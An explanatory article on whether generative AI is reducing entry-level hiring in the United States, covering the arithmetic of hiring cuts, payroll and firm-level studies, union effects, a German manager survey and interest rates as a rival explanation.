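# Job displacement through unfilled posts, and what it means for gradual human disempowerment

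## How employment can fall without layoffs

Job displacement through unfilled posts occurs when employment in an occupation falls without dismissals. Employers stop replacing some of the people who leave, or open fewer junior positions than they once would have. Existing workers keep their jobs, and the people who lose out are those who would otherwise have been hired. Economists have studied the process mainly in factories. It drew wider attention after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when employment of Americans in their early twenties began to lag behind that of older colleagues in the occupations most exposed to generative AI.

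The cause of the lag is disputed. Some researchers blame AI. Others point to interest rates, the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom or work moving abroad, and some see only the usual way economies absorb new machines. Writers on AI risk have a longer-term worry called gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that humans will lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation, without any sudden takeover. All of these positions rely on the same accounting of hires and departures.

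### Posts, vacancies and departures

An unfilled post is a job that an employer could have offered but did not, either because it did not replace someone who left or because it never opened a new position. A vacancy is defined more narrowly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note*, which sets out the definitions for the main US survey of hiring and departures, defines a job opening as a specific position with work to do, which could start within 30 days and for which the employer is actively recruiting from outside. Suppose an analyst leaves a bank and the manager decides that the rest of the team can do the work with an AI tool. The bank is not recruiting for the post, so the survey does not count it as an opening.

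A separation is any end of a job, whether by resignation, retirement, dismissal or layoff. Hiring someone to replace a worker who has left is a backfill, and attrition is the shrinking of a workforce through departures that employers do not backfill. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, departures create many more openings than growth does in most occupations, so employers who become more selective about which departures to backfill reduce the main source of openings. The bureau's *Employment Projections Data Definitions* include the caveat that in declining occupations, not all separations result in openings.

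AI exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work current AI could do, or how much of it people already use AI for. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) describes two common versions. One, by Eloundou and colleagues, gives full weight to tasks that a worker could finish in half the time or less with GPT-4 alone, and half weight to tasks that would also require additional software to reach that speed. The other, from the AI company Anthropic, starts from the same list of feasible tasks and keeps only those for which work use of its Claude models passes a threshold. It gives full weight to fully automated use and half weight to use that assists the worker. A high score on either index does not show that a particular employer uses AI, since paralegals count as exposed even at a law firm that bans chatbots.

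### The arithmetic of a hiring cut

Employment obeys an identity:

employment next year = employment now + hires − separations

In January 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 5.3 million hires and 5.1 million separations in the United States, a net gain of about 200,000 jobs. Only 1.6 million of those separations were layoffs or discharges, while 3.1 million were quits. Employers could have left the jobs from the other 3.5 million departures unfilled without dismissing anyone. Layoffs have stayed rare since. In October 2026 they were 1% of employment, near historic lows, while the hiring rate was 3.4%, according to *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026).

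In a hypothetical occupation with 1,000 workers, 15% leave each year and employers hire 150 people, so the total holds steady. Then yearly hires drop to 90 and stay there. To see what happens by age, we also assume that every new hire is 22 and that workers of all ages are equally likely to leave.

| Year | Leavers | Hires | Employment | Aged 22–25 | Aged 26 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 150 | 150 | 1,000 | 478 | 522 |
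| 1 | 150 | 90 | 940 | 418 | 522 |
| 2 | 141 | 90 | 889 | 367 | 522 |
| 3 | 133 | 90 | 846 | 324 | 522 |
| 4 | 127 | 90 | 809 | 287 | 522 |
| Long run | 90 | 90 | 600 | 287 | 313 |

Employment settles at 600 because that is the size at which 15% of the workforce equals 90 people. After ten years the occupation still has about 680 workers. The number of leavers also falls, from 150 to 127 in four years, because there are fewer workers, though each is as likely to leave as before.

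The age columns matter most for the dispute about AI. Within four years, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 falls by 40% and the occupation as a whole shrinks by about 19%, while the number of workers aged 26 and over stays the same. The example doesn't involve AI or any difference between junior and senior tasks, and a budget freeze would produce the same table. A general hiring slowdown can therefore, by itself, cause a loss that falls almost entirely on young workers.

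This pattern is less clear in real occupations, because employers also hire people in their thirties and fifties, so a hiring slowdown affects every age group. The 15% is a round number, but a reasonable one. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Annual average total separations rates by industry and region, not seasonally adjusted*, monthly separations in 2025 averaged 2.1% of employment in finance and insurance and 2.8% in information, or roughly 25% and 34% over a year. Those figures include layoffs and moves within an occupation, such as a programmer changing software companies, so a lower figure for leaving the occupation altogether is plausible.

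Researchers can partly guard against being misled by the age pattern by using a triple difference. They take the change for young workers relative to older workers in exposed jobs and subtract the same comparison in other jobs. A hiring slowdown cancels out if it is proportionally the same everywhere and if turnover and hiring ages are alike in both sets of jobs, but not if hiring slows more in exposed jobs, for whatever reason. Applying the identity to an age band also requires accounting for people who age into or out of it. Meng and Chen add a term for this, which explains why the older group in the table holds steady for four years and then starts to shrink as the smaller cohorts turn 26 and enter it.

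### Why employers cut hiring first

An employer who wants fewer staff can dismiss people or wait for them to leave. Dismissal brings severance pay, notice periods and the risk of a lawsuit over who was chosen. It also unsettles the people who remain, and those with the best offers elsewhere tend to leave first. An incumbent, meaning a worker who already holds a job when a technology arrives, knows the firm's clients and systems, and the firm loses that knowledge in a layoff. Not hiring an applicant costs the firm nothing this year. It does cost the firm later, because firms use entry posts to screen people, train them in the firm's routines and build the pool from which they promote, but that expense falls on another manager's budget.

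Employers do seem to behave this way when demand falls. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that layoffs did not start to rise substantially until nearly a year into the 2007–09 recession. Rules and institutions also help protect existing employees. *Organized Labor Versus Robots* (2025) finds that works councils (elected bodies that represent employees at the workplace) lowered existing workers' risk of separation from their employer in German plants that brought in industrial robots. Seniority rules protect long-serving staff, but they also mean that the newest recruits are the first to go if layoffs do come.

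Uncertainty about the technology also discourages hiring. Suppose an employer thinks AI may be able to do a junior analyst's work in two years but is not sure. The employer has a reason to wait, even if the work would justify hiring an analyst now, because filling the post later is easier than dismissing someone.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, write this reasoning down as a model with two periods. A firm picks its workforce n₀ today and n₁ tomorrow. Each worker today costs a wage w₀ plus a hiring cost c, and each worker it lets go tomorrow costs φ. If the firm expects no layoffs, it hires until the last worker's output just covers the cost of employing that worker:

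A₀f′(n₀) = w₀ + c

Here A₀ is productivity and f′(n₀) is what one more worker adds to production. If the firm expects to be shedding staff tomorrow, the condition becomes

A₀f′(n₀) = w₀ + c + βφ

where β is the weight it puts on the future. The extra term βφ is the discounted cost of dismissing the same worker later, and it acts like a tax on hiring now. Some invented numbers give a feel for the size. Let wage and hiring cost together be $60,000, dismissal $10,000 and β 0.95. The effective cost of a worker rises to $69,500, or 16%. If output grows with the square root of the workforce, the firm starts with about a quarter fewer workers, before any machine has done any of their work. A firm that gives automation only even odds would restrain itself less, since it weighs the dismissal cost by its probability.

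In the simplest version of the model, Hosseini and Lichtinger represent labour-saving progress as higher future productivity. But in these equations, higher productivity alone makes the firm want more workers, so something else must cause the layoffs it fears. Their second version addresses this by letting machines take over a share of the tasks, which in their account lowers what another worker adds. The model also doesn't include workers' ages. Everyone in the first period is a new hire, so the loss falls on the young only if one adds, as in the table, that new hires are mostly young.

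The model is a conjecture about events since 2022, and Hosseini and Lichtinger treat it as one. It would explain why junior employment at AI-adopting firms fell so soon after ChatGPT appeared, when automation normally takes years to affect jobs, and why it fell mostly through slower hiring. Mentions of AI on companies' earnings calls began to rise in late 2022, which is consistent with the model, but their data do not allow a direct test of what firms expected. They also point out that if employers have overestimated what AI will soon do, the fall in junior jobs may prove temporary. The tax on hiring in the model consists of that expectation, so it would disappear if employers stopped holding it.

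### Unions and the shift from old to young

If dismissal costs lead firms to cut hiring instead of laying people off, young workers should lose most where those costs are highest. Huetsch (2024), in *Technological Change and Unions*, tests this on an earlier wave of automation. He argues that unions raise the cost of layoffs, so firms that automate in unionised places adjust through hiring, which shifts the harm from older workers to incoming ones. Firms there also start shrinking early, since hiring fewer workers in 1980, for example, leaves fewer to lay off when they automate further.

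Huetsch begins with a thought experiment. Two labour markets have the same spread of workers aged 20 to 60, and a shock forces both to shrink. In the first, layoffs are free and fall evenly on all ages, so the age mix never changes. In the second, layoffs are prohibitively expensive, so firms cut hiring instead. After ten years, the second market is short of workers under 30, and after thirty years it is short of workers under 50. The shortage reaches older ages as the smaller cohorts age, and this pattern indicates a past hiring cut.

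His data cover routine manual workers, whose jobs follow set instructions, across US metropolitan areas from 1980 to 2019. He compares areas at the 10th and 90th percentiles of union coverage, which are 29 percentage points apart. During the 1980s, the share of these workers who were under 30 fell by about 4 percentage points more in the highly unionised areas, equal to 11% of its 1980 level. Their pay also fell by about 6 points relative to that of workers over 30. The difference in age mix between the areas was widest around age 30 in 1990 and around age 50 in 2010, much as the thought experiment predicts. Unions also sped up the decline of routine manual work as a whole, by an extra 2.5 percentage points of employment during the 1980s, but they had little effect on its eventual size, as the less unionised areas had mostly caught up by 2019.

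In Huetsch's full model, the cost of firing rises with the square of the number of workers fired, so firms have a reason to spread cuts over many years. Strong unions then reduce incumbents' losses from automation by up to 4% of lifetime consumption and increase entrants' losses by up to 2%. Entrants lose less than incumbents gain because they can still choose another occupation, although their move into other work holds down wages there. Firms also want a mix of experience levels, which limits how far they will cut entry-level hiring.

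The evidence is good but not conclusive. Huetsch measures union coverage as an average over 1995 to 2005, after the decade in which the largest effects appear, and his checks with earlier figures go back only to 1986. The age pattern is harder to explain away. *Unions and Automation Risk*, which uses data on individual establishments, gives his findings some independent support but also qualifies them. In its data, automation could increase the hiring of junior and unskilled production workers, but unions cancelled the increase. Automation therefore does not always reduce the hiring of beginners, though protecting incumbents may still do so.

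It is doubtful that unions matter in the current episode. Meng and Chen split US data by union membership and find that young workers' relative decline in exposed industries was around 6 percentage points deeper where membership was above the median, as Huetsch would predict. But the difference is practically zero when they compare states with and without right-to-work laws, which weaken unions by barring compulsory fees. They ran both checks after seeing their main results and don't claim that either shows causation. American software companies and banks also have few unions. Huetsch's general mechanism still applies, because severance, lawsuits and lost know-how make dismissal expensive even in an office with no union.

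### When layoffs should come first

Attrition can shrink a workforce only as fast as people leave. If a new system removes the need for 300 of the 1,000 workers in the earlier example within a year, about 150 will leave anyway, but employers must dismiss the other 150 even if they hire no one. Over a little more than two years, a complete hiring freeze would eliminate all 300 jobs without layoffs. Sudden adoption therefore makes layoffs more likely, especially when it is unexpected, because firms can only hold back on hiring for a change they foresee. Workers may also leave from jobs that are still needed. If AI takes over the work of one department, resignations in others help little unless staff can transfer.

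Low turnover lowers the limit further. At the 2025 separation rates published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a total hiring freeze would shrink the workforce by a fifth in about four months in restaurants and hotels, ten or eleven months in finance and insurance, and about fifteen months in government. The actual times would be longer because the separation rates include some layoffs. Attrition also slows when many employers freeze hiring at once, because fewer people quit when they have no job to go to. Irwin reported that the US quits rate fell to 2.1% in October 2026.

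A company that may soon miss payroll needs to reduce its wage bill now and cares little about saving on severance next year. Layoffs at a struggling firm are therefore weak evidence about AI, whatever reason the firm gives publicly. Early layoffs at a profitable firm with high turnover and plenty of warning would be much harder to reconcile with the theory. Where cuts follow seniority, the most recent hires go first, which leaves the workforce short of young people, as a hiring freeze does.

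## The view that AI is closing entry-level jobs first

Many junior office jobs consist largely of work that a language model can now do, such as drafting routine documents, fixing small bugs and answering customers' standard questions. On this view, employers began hiring fewer beginners soon after ChatGPT appeared but kept the experienced staff who can direct the software and check its output. Layoffs would then stay rare, and older workers would barely notice the change.

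Most of the evidence for this view comes from two large American studies, one comparing occupations and the other comparing firms. The studies have different weaknesses, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

### The payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks employment using records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. The first version came out in August 2025, and the August 2026 revision has data up to June 2026. The sample covers full-time workers under 70 at firms with records for every month since January 2021, which is between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. That is enough to follow young workers in particular occupations month by month, whereas household surveys interview too few of them to give steady figures.

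The sample over-represents large employers, manufacturing and wholesale trade, and under-represents retail and catering. Very few of its firms have under 10 staff. It also includes only firms that survived until 2026, which is probably why its total employment grew by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice as fast as national payrolls. A graduate who joined a new start-up instead of a bank would not appear in it.

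Brynjolfsson and colleagues sort occupations into five equal groups by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure score. Labourers, cleaners and plumbers are in the least exposed group. Customer service representatives, accountants, receptionists and software developers are in the most exposed group. Chief executives are also in the most exposed group, because the score measures how exposed an occupation's tasks are, not the risk of losing the job.

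Between November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles. In the other three it grew by about 10%. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed occupations therefore had 89 at the end and the less exposed ones had 110. To keep pace, the exposed occupations would also have needed 110, so the shortfall is

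1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.19, or 19%.

Employment of young workers in exposed jobs fell by 11%, and the rest of the 19% comes from growth in less exposed jobs. The 19% figure depends on the assumption that, without AI, jobs for young accountants would have grown as fast as jobs for young care workers. It may also count some people twice. If graduates who can't find office work take warehouse jobs, they lower employment in exposed jobs and raise it in less exposed ones.

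By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it has kept widening. The result also depends somewhat on how the paper handles missing job titles. ADP has no title for about 30% of the workers, and the paper fills in what it can from each person's other records. In June 2026, employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile was 12% below its November 2022 level with the filled-in titles and 8% below without them.

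Older workers in the same occupations did much better. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed quintiles. This difference by age is the main reason to suspect a cause specific to junior work, since a slump in accountancy should hurt accountants of every age. But as the arithmetic of a hiring cut showed, any hiring slowdown falls mainly on the young, whatever its cause, so the age pattern alone can't show that AI is responsible.

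The loss is too small to show up in total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and employment in the most exposed quintile as a whole grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for all occupations. The paper finds no economy-wide displacement. Even among the young, total employment fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline.

### Hiring, departures and pay

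To measure hiring and departures separately, Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker is on a firm's payroll but was not there the month before, and a separation when a worker disappears from it. They add up each over twelve months and divide by the headcount a year earlier.

Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 for every age group, in exposed and unexposed jobs alike. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed fifth of jobs as in the least exposed fifth. Departures therefore can't account for the gap, but hiring can, because the difference in hiring rates between young workers in more and less exposed jobs opened up after 2022. The two rates also affect each other, since a firm that loses fewer people has fewer posts to refill.

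Base pay has hardly moved. Starting salaries of young recruits show no clear relationship with AI exposure. Among people who stayed at the same firm, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true at all ages. A shortage of applicants would normally push starting pay up, so the lack of a rise is mild evidence against the idea that fewer young people want these jobs. Weak demand for workers would normally push pay down, though employers are often slow to cut the salaries they offer. The records also leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the well-paid occupations where exposure is high.

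### Automating and complementary use

The payroll study's most direct evidence for AI's role comes from how people use it. Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude by work task and by the kind of help the user wants. Handing over a whole task counts as automating use, as does pasting in error messages until a program works. Learning about a subject, improving a draft with Claude and having one's own work checked count as complementary use.

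Brynjolfsson and colleagues relate employment growth in each occupation jointly to both kinds of use and the overall amount of use. The table gives their estimates next to the simple comparison of the most and least exposed quintiles. All figures are percentage-point differences in employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026.

| Age | Most against least exposed quintile | One standard deviation more automating use | One standard deviation more complementary use |
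|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.8 | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −3.6 | +1.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | −0.8 | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −0.6 | +1.5 |

Using AI to automate work is associated with large job losses for the youngest group, smaller losses for workers in their late twenties and little change for older workers. Complementary use is associated with clear job gains only for workers over 40. For the young, the estimate is too close to zero to distinguish from no effect, so complementary use appears neither to harm them nor to create jobs for them. More recent usage data show a similar pattern.

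The effect of higher interest rates should not depend on whether chatbot users delegate a task or discuss it, so a purely economic explanation does not easily explain this pattern. The evidence has weaknesses, though, because Claude itself classifies the conversations and its users are not typical workers. People may also delegate most in occupations full of simple, separable tasks, which employers can move abroad or drop for reasons unrelated to AI.

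The decline also varies by state. Employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19% in the states with the most Claude use relative to their labour force, and fell least in the states with the least use. Those states may differ in other ways, such as the size of their technology industries. But technology jobs do not explain all of the decline, since leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the occupation-level estimate and leaving out technology firms reduces it only slightly.

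### How firm the payroll result is

Earlier versions of the study led with an estimate that compared young workers in more and less exposed jobs within the same firm. This comparison removes the effect of anything that hits the whole firm, such as a lost contract. The new version leads with the 19% because it needs no modelling choices. That is a fair reason, but the within-firm estimate has also weakened. With improved occupation codes and missing titles filled in, the decline in the most exposed quintile fell from about 11% to about 5% under the 2025 sample rules, and it can no longer be distinguished from zero. The decline in the next most exposed quintile has held up, at about 12%.

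The gap is smaller in national data. In the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau household survey, employment of young workers grew only about 2 percentage points less in the most exposed quintile of jobs than in the least exposed one between 2022 and 2024, compared with a gap of 13 points in the ADP sample. The two sources agree closely on professional services, information and finance, where the gaps are 21 and 23 points. They disagree most on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows faster growth in the more exposed jobs, although changes to the Census Bureau's population weights explain part of that. The payroll result is therefore most believable for entry-level office work in the private sector, and the 19% is a poor guide to the whole economy.

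Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen call their findings "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates" in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a short summary of the revision. The gap remains with controls for interest rates and remote work but shrinks by about half with a control for education. They think AI may well play a meaningful part but don't claim to know how large.

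### Firms that adopted AI

Exposure scores don't show which employers use AI, and neither does the payroll study's data, because ADP hides the names of its client firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger identify individual employers from LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements collected by the data company Revelio Labs. The May 2026 version of their paper covers 65 million workers at 281,111 American firms from 2015 to early 2025.

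They look for advertisements for "GenAI integrators", their term for people hired to build generative AI into a firm's work. A search of 199 million postings for keywords such as "LLM" and "prompt engineering" finds about 603,000. A language model then reads these and keeps the roughly 132,000 in which the employer is recruiting an integrator. They count any firm with at least one such posting as an adopter, which gives 10,433 firms, or 3.7% of the sample, with 16% of its employment. They check this measure against LinkedIn job descriptions. Between early 2021 and late 2024, the share mentioning generative AI rose by about 3.5 percentage points at adopters and by 0.7 points at other firms.

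Juniors here are workers in the lowest two of Revelio's seven seniority levels, which are based on job title, work history and age. From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same trend at future adopters as at other firms. It began to fall behind at adopters in early 2023, and six quarters later it was about 9% lower than at non-adopters. Senior employment had grown faster at adopters than at non-adopters since 2015, and that trend did not change when ChatGPT arrived.

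Hosseini and Lichtinger also compare juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter, and again find a relative fall in junior employment of about 9%. By early 2025, junior jobs in highly exposed occupations at firms that adopted AI had shrunk by about 7% relative to those in the least exposed occupations. Senior jobs in the same highly exposed occupations kept growing.

Reduced hiring accounts for the fall in junior employment. After the start of 2023, the average adopter hired 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter than the comparison implies it otherwise would have, while 1.1 fewer juniors left. The net loss is about 3 juniors per quarter, or 17 to 18 after six quarters. That is about 8% of the junior staff at the average adopter, which has 546 employees, about 41% of them junior. The result is close to the 9% estimated from the employment figures, which is reassuring because the calculations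 differ.

The paper also misleadingly describes the fall in hiring as an 80% reduction. It divides the 4.0 by average junior hiring across all firms, about 5 per quarter, but adopters are much larger. They hire about 30 people per quarter, roughly half of them junior, so the loss is closer to 25% of their junior hiring.

### What comparing firms adds

If interest rates or offshoring reduced demand for junior accountants everywhere, a researcher who compared accountancy with plumbing would wrongly blame AI. Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't would avoid this error, as long as interest rates or offshoring made both groups cut back on junior accountants by the same amount.

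Junior hiring at firms that adopted AI might have diverged from hiring at other firms even without AI. Adopters have about five times as many employees as other firms, and a smaller share of those employees are junior. About half of adopters are in professional services or information, compared with a fifth of other firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger allow for shocks that affect juniors and seniors differently in each broad industry, and they find no sign that adopters were unusually sensitive to interest rates before 2022. But firms choose when to adopt AI, and statistical controls cannot make that choice random. A company that decides to reorganise may cut its graduate intake and advertise for an AI integrator as part of the same plan. The advertisement would then be a sign of the reorganisation, and the cut in graduate hiring might have happened without any AI.

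The main comparison also has a timing problem, because it counts a firm as an adopter from the start if it advertised for an integrator by March 2025. Junior employment began to fall in early 2023, when most of these firms had not yet advertised for one. The paper therefore also lines firms up by the date of their first integrator posting. Junior employment shows no unusual movement in the eight quarters before that date, starts to fall about two quarters after it and is about 8% lower after eight quarters. This is probably the strongest single piece of evidence that AI is the cause, although a reorganisation that begins with the advertisement would produce the same pattern.

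Other errors may hide part of the effect. If employees use ChatGPT without a formal project, their firm counts as a non-adopter, which makes adopters and non-adopters look more alike than they are. The comparison also does not measure how many junior jobs the economy lost, because some of the people whom adopters did not hire will have found work at other firms.

### Why beginners would lose most

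Experiments mostly find that AI helps beginners more than experts. In one customer support trial that Hosseini and Lichtinger cite, productivity rose by about 14% on average, and novices gained most. This is a puzzle for the view that AI is closing entry-level jobs first, because it seems odd that firms would want fewer of the workers whom AI helps most.

Their answer starts from a list of tasks in order of complexity, with juniors doing the simpler ones and seniors the rest. AI takes over some tasks at the simple end, which reduces the need for juniors. It also makes juniors better at moderately hard tasks, so they may take a few over from seniors, which increases the need for them. For tasks that juniors keep, the amount of junior labour needed changes by a factor of

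ρ(1 + δ)^(σ − 1)

where δ is the gain in junior productivity. The symbol σ measures how easily the firm can make do with more of one task and less of another. The factor ρ is at most 1 and reflects the firm's shift towards tasks that AI has made cheaper.

Suppose AI makes juniors 25% more productive. If the firm needs tasks in fairly fixed proportions, with σ at 0.5, the second part of the formula comes to 0.89. The firm then needs at least 11% less junior labour for the tasks that juniors still do. For example, a lawsuit has a set number of documents, so the firm needs fewer paralegals if each one works faster. With σ at 2, the second part comes to 1.25, and the firm might want more juniors.

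The model holds the firm's total output fixed. If cheaper legal work attracts more clients, however, a law firm may end up hiring more paralegals. So AI could help each beginner and still reduce the number of beginners, as in the model, but the first effect doesn't have to lead to the second.

Hosseini and Lichtinger test parts of the model on 355,013 job postings from 1,000 firms. At firms that adopted AI, tasks that AI can speed up became rarer in junior postings after ChatGPT's release. For each standard deviation of exposure to AI, the drop was about 4 percentage points larger than at other firms, a result at the edge of statistical significance. There was no such drop in senior postings. There is also no sign that juniors are taking over senior tasks, the one change in the model that would clearly help juniors.

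### Codified and tacit knowledge

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI would take over junior tasks first because language models learn mainly from text, and so should be better at codified knowledge than tacit knowledge. People can learn codified knowledge, such as tax rules or the syntax of a programming language, from textbooks and written procedures. Tacit knowledge, such as how to tell that a client is about to leave, comes from experience and mentoring. New graduates have a good deal of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge, while experienced workers have both.

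To test this, they had a language model rate 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 for codified knowledge and for tacit knowledge, using ADP's job descriptions. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores, while employment of older workers grew faster in those with high tacit scores.

The test is rough because the instructions to the model put mathematics and law under codified knowledge, and management and creative thinking under tacit knowledge, although most professional jobs mix them. Jobs with high codified scores are also mostly graduate jobs. After controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the codified result is no longer statistically significant, while the tacit result for experienced workers remains significant. The explanation is therefore less well supported for young people than for experienced workers.

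Employers can also change junior jobs without abolishing them. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) score 9.4 million American job postings from January 2021 to June 2025 for exposure to generative AI. They base the scores on the tasks each posting lists, so an occupation's exposure can change over time. Average exposure was lower from the third quarter of 2023 than before. About 52% of the decline came from employers advertising fewer jobs in exposed occupations, about 39% from changes in the tasks listed within occupations, and the rest from the two combined. All three mattered in junior postings. Some beginners may therefore be taking jobs that have the same titles as before but involve different work.

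These results only partly fit the idea that AI affects beginners first. Wang and colleagues find that senior postings adjusted earlier than junior ones, mainly through changes in which jobs employers advertised. Average exposure started falling after early 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so AI can't be the only cause.

### An experiment on managers

Employment data can't show why a manager left a junior post unfilled. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) asked managers about this choice directly. In the summer of 2026 they surveyed 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy, which includes software, media and services such as tax advice. They asked each manager to imagine a long-term need for more entry-level work. For a random half, the work consisted of standardised, clearly structured tasks, such as maintaining data and answering recurring customer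 questions. For the others, it consisted of tasks that require professional judgement, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving, such as preparing recommendations for individual customers.

The managers then rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee, from 1 for very unlikely to 5 for very likely. The average was 3.21 for standardised tasks and 0.54 points lower for complex tasks, after adjustment for differences between firms and managers. Managers rated the importance of human review of AI output at 4.32 for standardised tasks and 0.15 points higher for complex ones.

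The descriptions were assigned at random, so differences between the firms can't easily explain the result. It supports the idea that junior workers are replaceable because of the tasks they usually get. If managers wanted fewer beginners simply because AI makes each one more productive, the type of task should have mattered little.

The experiment is a looser test of the distinction between codified and tacit knowledge. Tax law is thoroughly codified, yet applying it to an unusual company takes judgement. The complex description also combined judgement, context and independence, so the experiment can't show which of them made managers less willing to choose AI. The average for complex tasks was still about 2.7, not far below the middle of the scale, so managers preferred people for such work but did not rule AI out. The choice was also hypothetical, with no salaries, software costs or actual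 applicants to consider.

Before the experiment, Rost and Stephany asked managers how AI would affect their firm's hiring over the next two years. Most expected no effect. For entry-level staff, 31% expected a decrease and 5.5% an increase, compared with 25% and 10% for experienced staff. Rost and Stephany had predicted that AI would raise demand for experienced workers, but more managers expected a decrease than an increase at both levels, and the gap was wider for entry-level staff.

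The answers also varied with revenue. Among firms whose revenue was falling and that expected it to fall further, 42% expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% of firms whose revenue was neither falling nor growing steadily. Firms with falling revenue may turn to AI to save money, or their managers may attribute to AI a hiring cut that weak sales would have forced anyway.

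## The view that other causes explain the fall

Occupations that score high on AI exposure also share other traits. They are mostly office jobs, and they cluster in finance, technology and professional services. Graduates hold many of them, and many can be done from home. Each trait has exposed these jobs to a separate shock since 2020. On this view, researchers have blamed AI for the effects of higher borrowing costs, remote work or a weak job market for graduates, because these affected much the same jobs.

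Statisticians call such a hidden cause a confounder. It goes along with AI exposure and would cut junior hiring even without AI. The usual remedy is to control for it by comparing more and less exposed occupations that are alike in the suspected trait. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do this in the ADP payroll data. The table shows how much employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 differed between the most and least exposed quintiles from November 2022 to June 2026. The figures are in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

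| Control | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −17.4 (3.8) |
| Share of postings that offer remote work | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
| Whether the work is feasible from home | −17.3 (4.0) | −17.1 (3.7) |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
| Interest rates, remote postings and graduates together | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

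Only education makes much difference. But a control is only as good as the measure behind it, and some of these measures are poor.

### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that the rate increases are the most plausible cause of the fall in junior employment. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI. They regard information, finance and insurance, and professional and technical services as the sectors most sensitive to the cost of capital, and point out that these sectors employ about 38% of workers in the most exposed quintile, against less than 2% in the least exposed.

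Their main evidence is timing. They use 238 million US job postings collected by Lightcast, a labour market data company. Postings for the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and dropped sharply over the rest of the year. Employment would have fallen with a lag, as people left and employers did not replace them. By June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, almost half of the fall in employment among young software and customer service workers had already happened. That gave firms very little time to reorganise work around a chatbot that often made things up, and OpenAI did not launch ChatGPT Enterprise, its version for companies, until that August. In late 2023, fewer than 6% of American businesses with 250 or more employees reported using AI to produce goods or services.

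Junior and senior postings in the exposed occupations also fell roughly in parallel. If AI were replacing beginners, junior postings should have fallen more. A hiring freeze at every level would still shrink the youngest age band first, for the arithmetical reasons given earlier. Postings also fell more steeply in exposed occupations than in others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the reason.

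Iscenko and Curto Millet support their case with a study by Zens and colleagues of how monetary policy affects different occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues obtained that study's data and found that AI-exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive and has little AI exposure. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, also finds only a limited role for interest rates. However, the ADP test is weaker than it looks from the near-identical figures in the table, because Zens and colleagues studied rate changes from before 2020, which affected mainly goods industries, and did not separate workers by age. Their measure may miss the effect of expensive funding on graduate hiring at software companies.

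The gap also kept widening after interest rates stopped rising and then fell, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues count against the explanation. But as in the earlier example, a single lasting cut in hiring shrinks the 22-to-25 group for four years, so a slump that began in 2022 and never ended could still be widening the gap in 2026. Interest rates less easily explain why hiring in exposed jobs did not recover once borrowing became cheaper.

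Defenders of the AI explanation have made some concessions on timing. In February 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that when they compare workers within the same firm, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024. They think other causes probably account for at least part of the earlier losses. This weakens the case that ChatGPT's release set off the fall, but 2024 is a more believable date than early 2023 for AI to start affecting hiring. The within-firm estimate has since weakened, so it isn't strong evidence for either side.

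Interest rates and AI could also explain different changes in hiring. An analysis of Swedish data in ProMarket attributes the overall fall in job postings to monetary policy, because Sweden's central bank began raising rates seven months before ChatGPT appeared. It still concludes that generative AI is changing who gets hired.

### Trends that began before ChatGPT

Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic. Office workers mostly kept their jobs while many people in less exposed work lost theirs. In the ADP data, young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020. That gain had disappeared by November 2022, and by June 2026 their relative employment had fallen about 17 points further.

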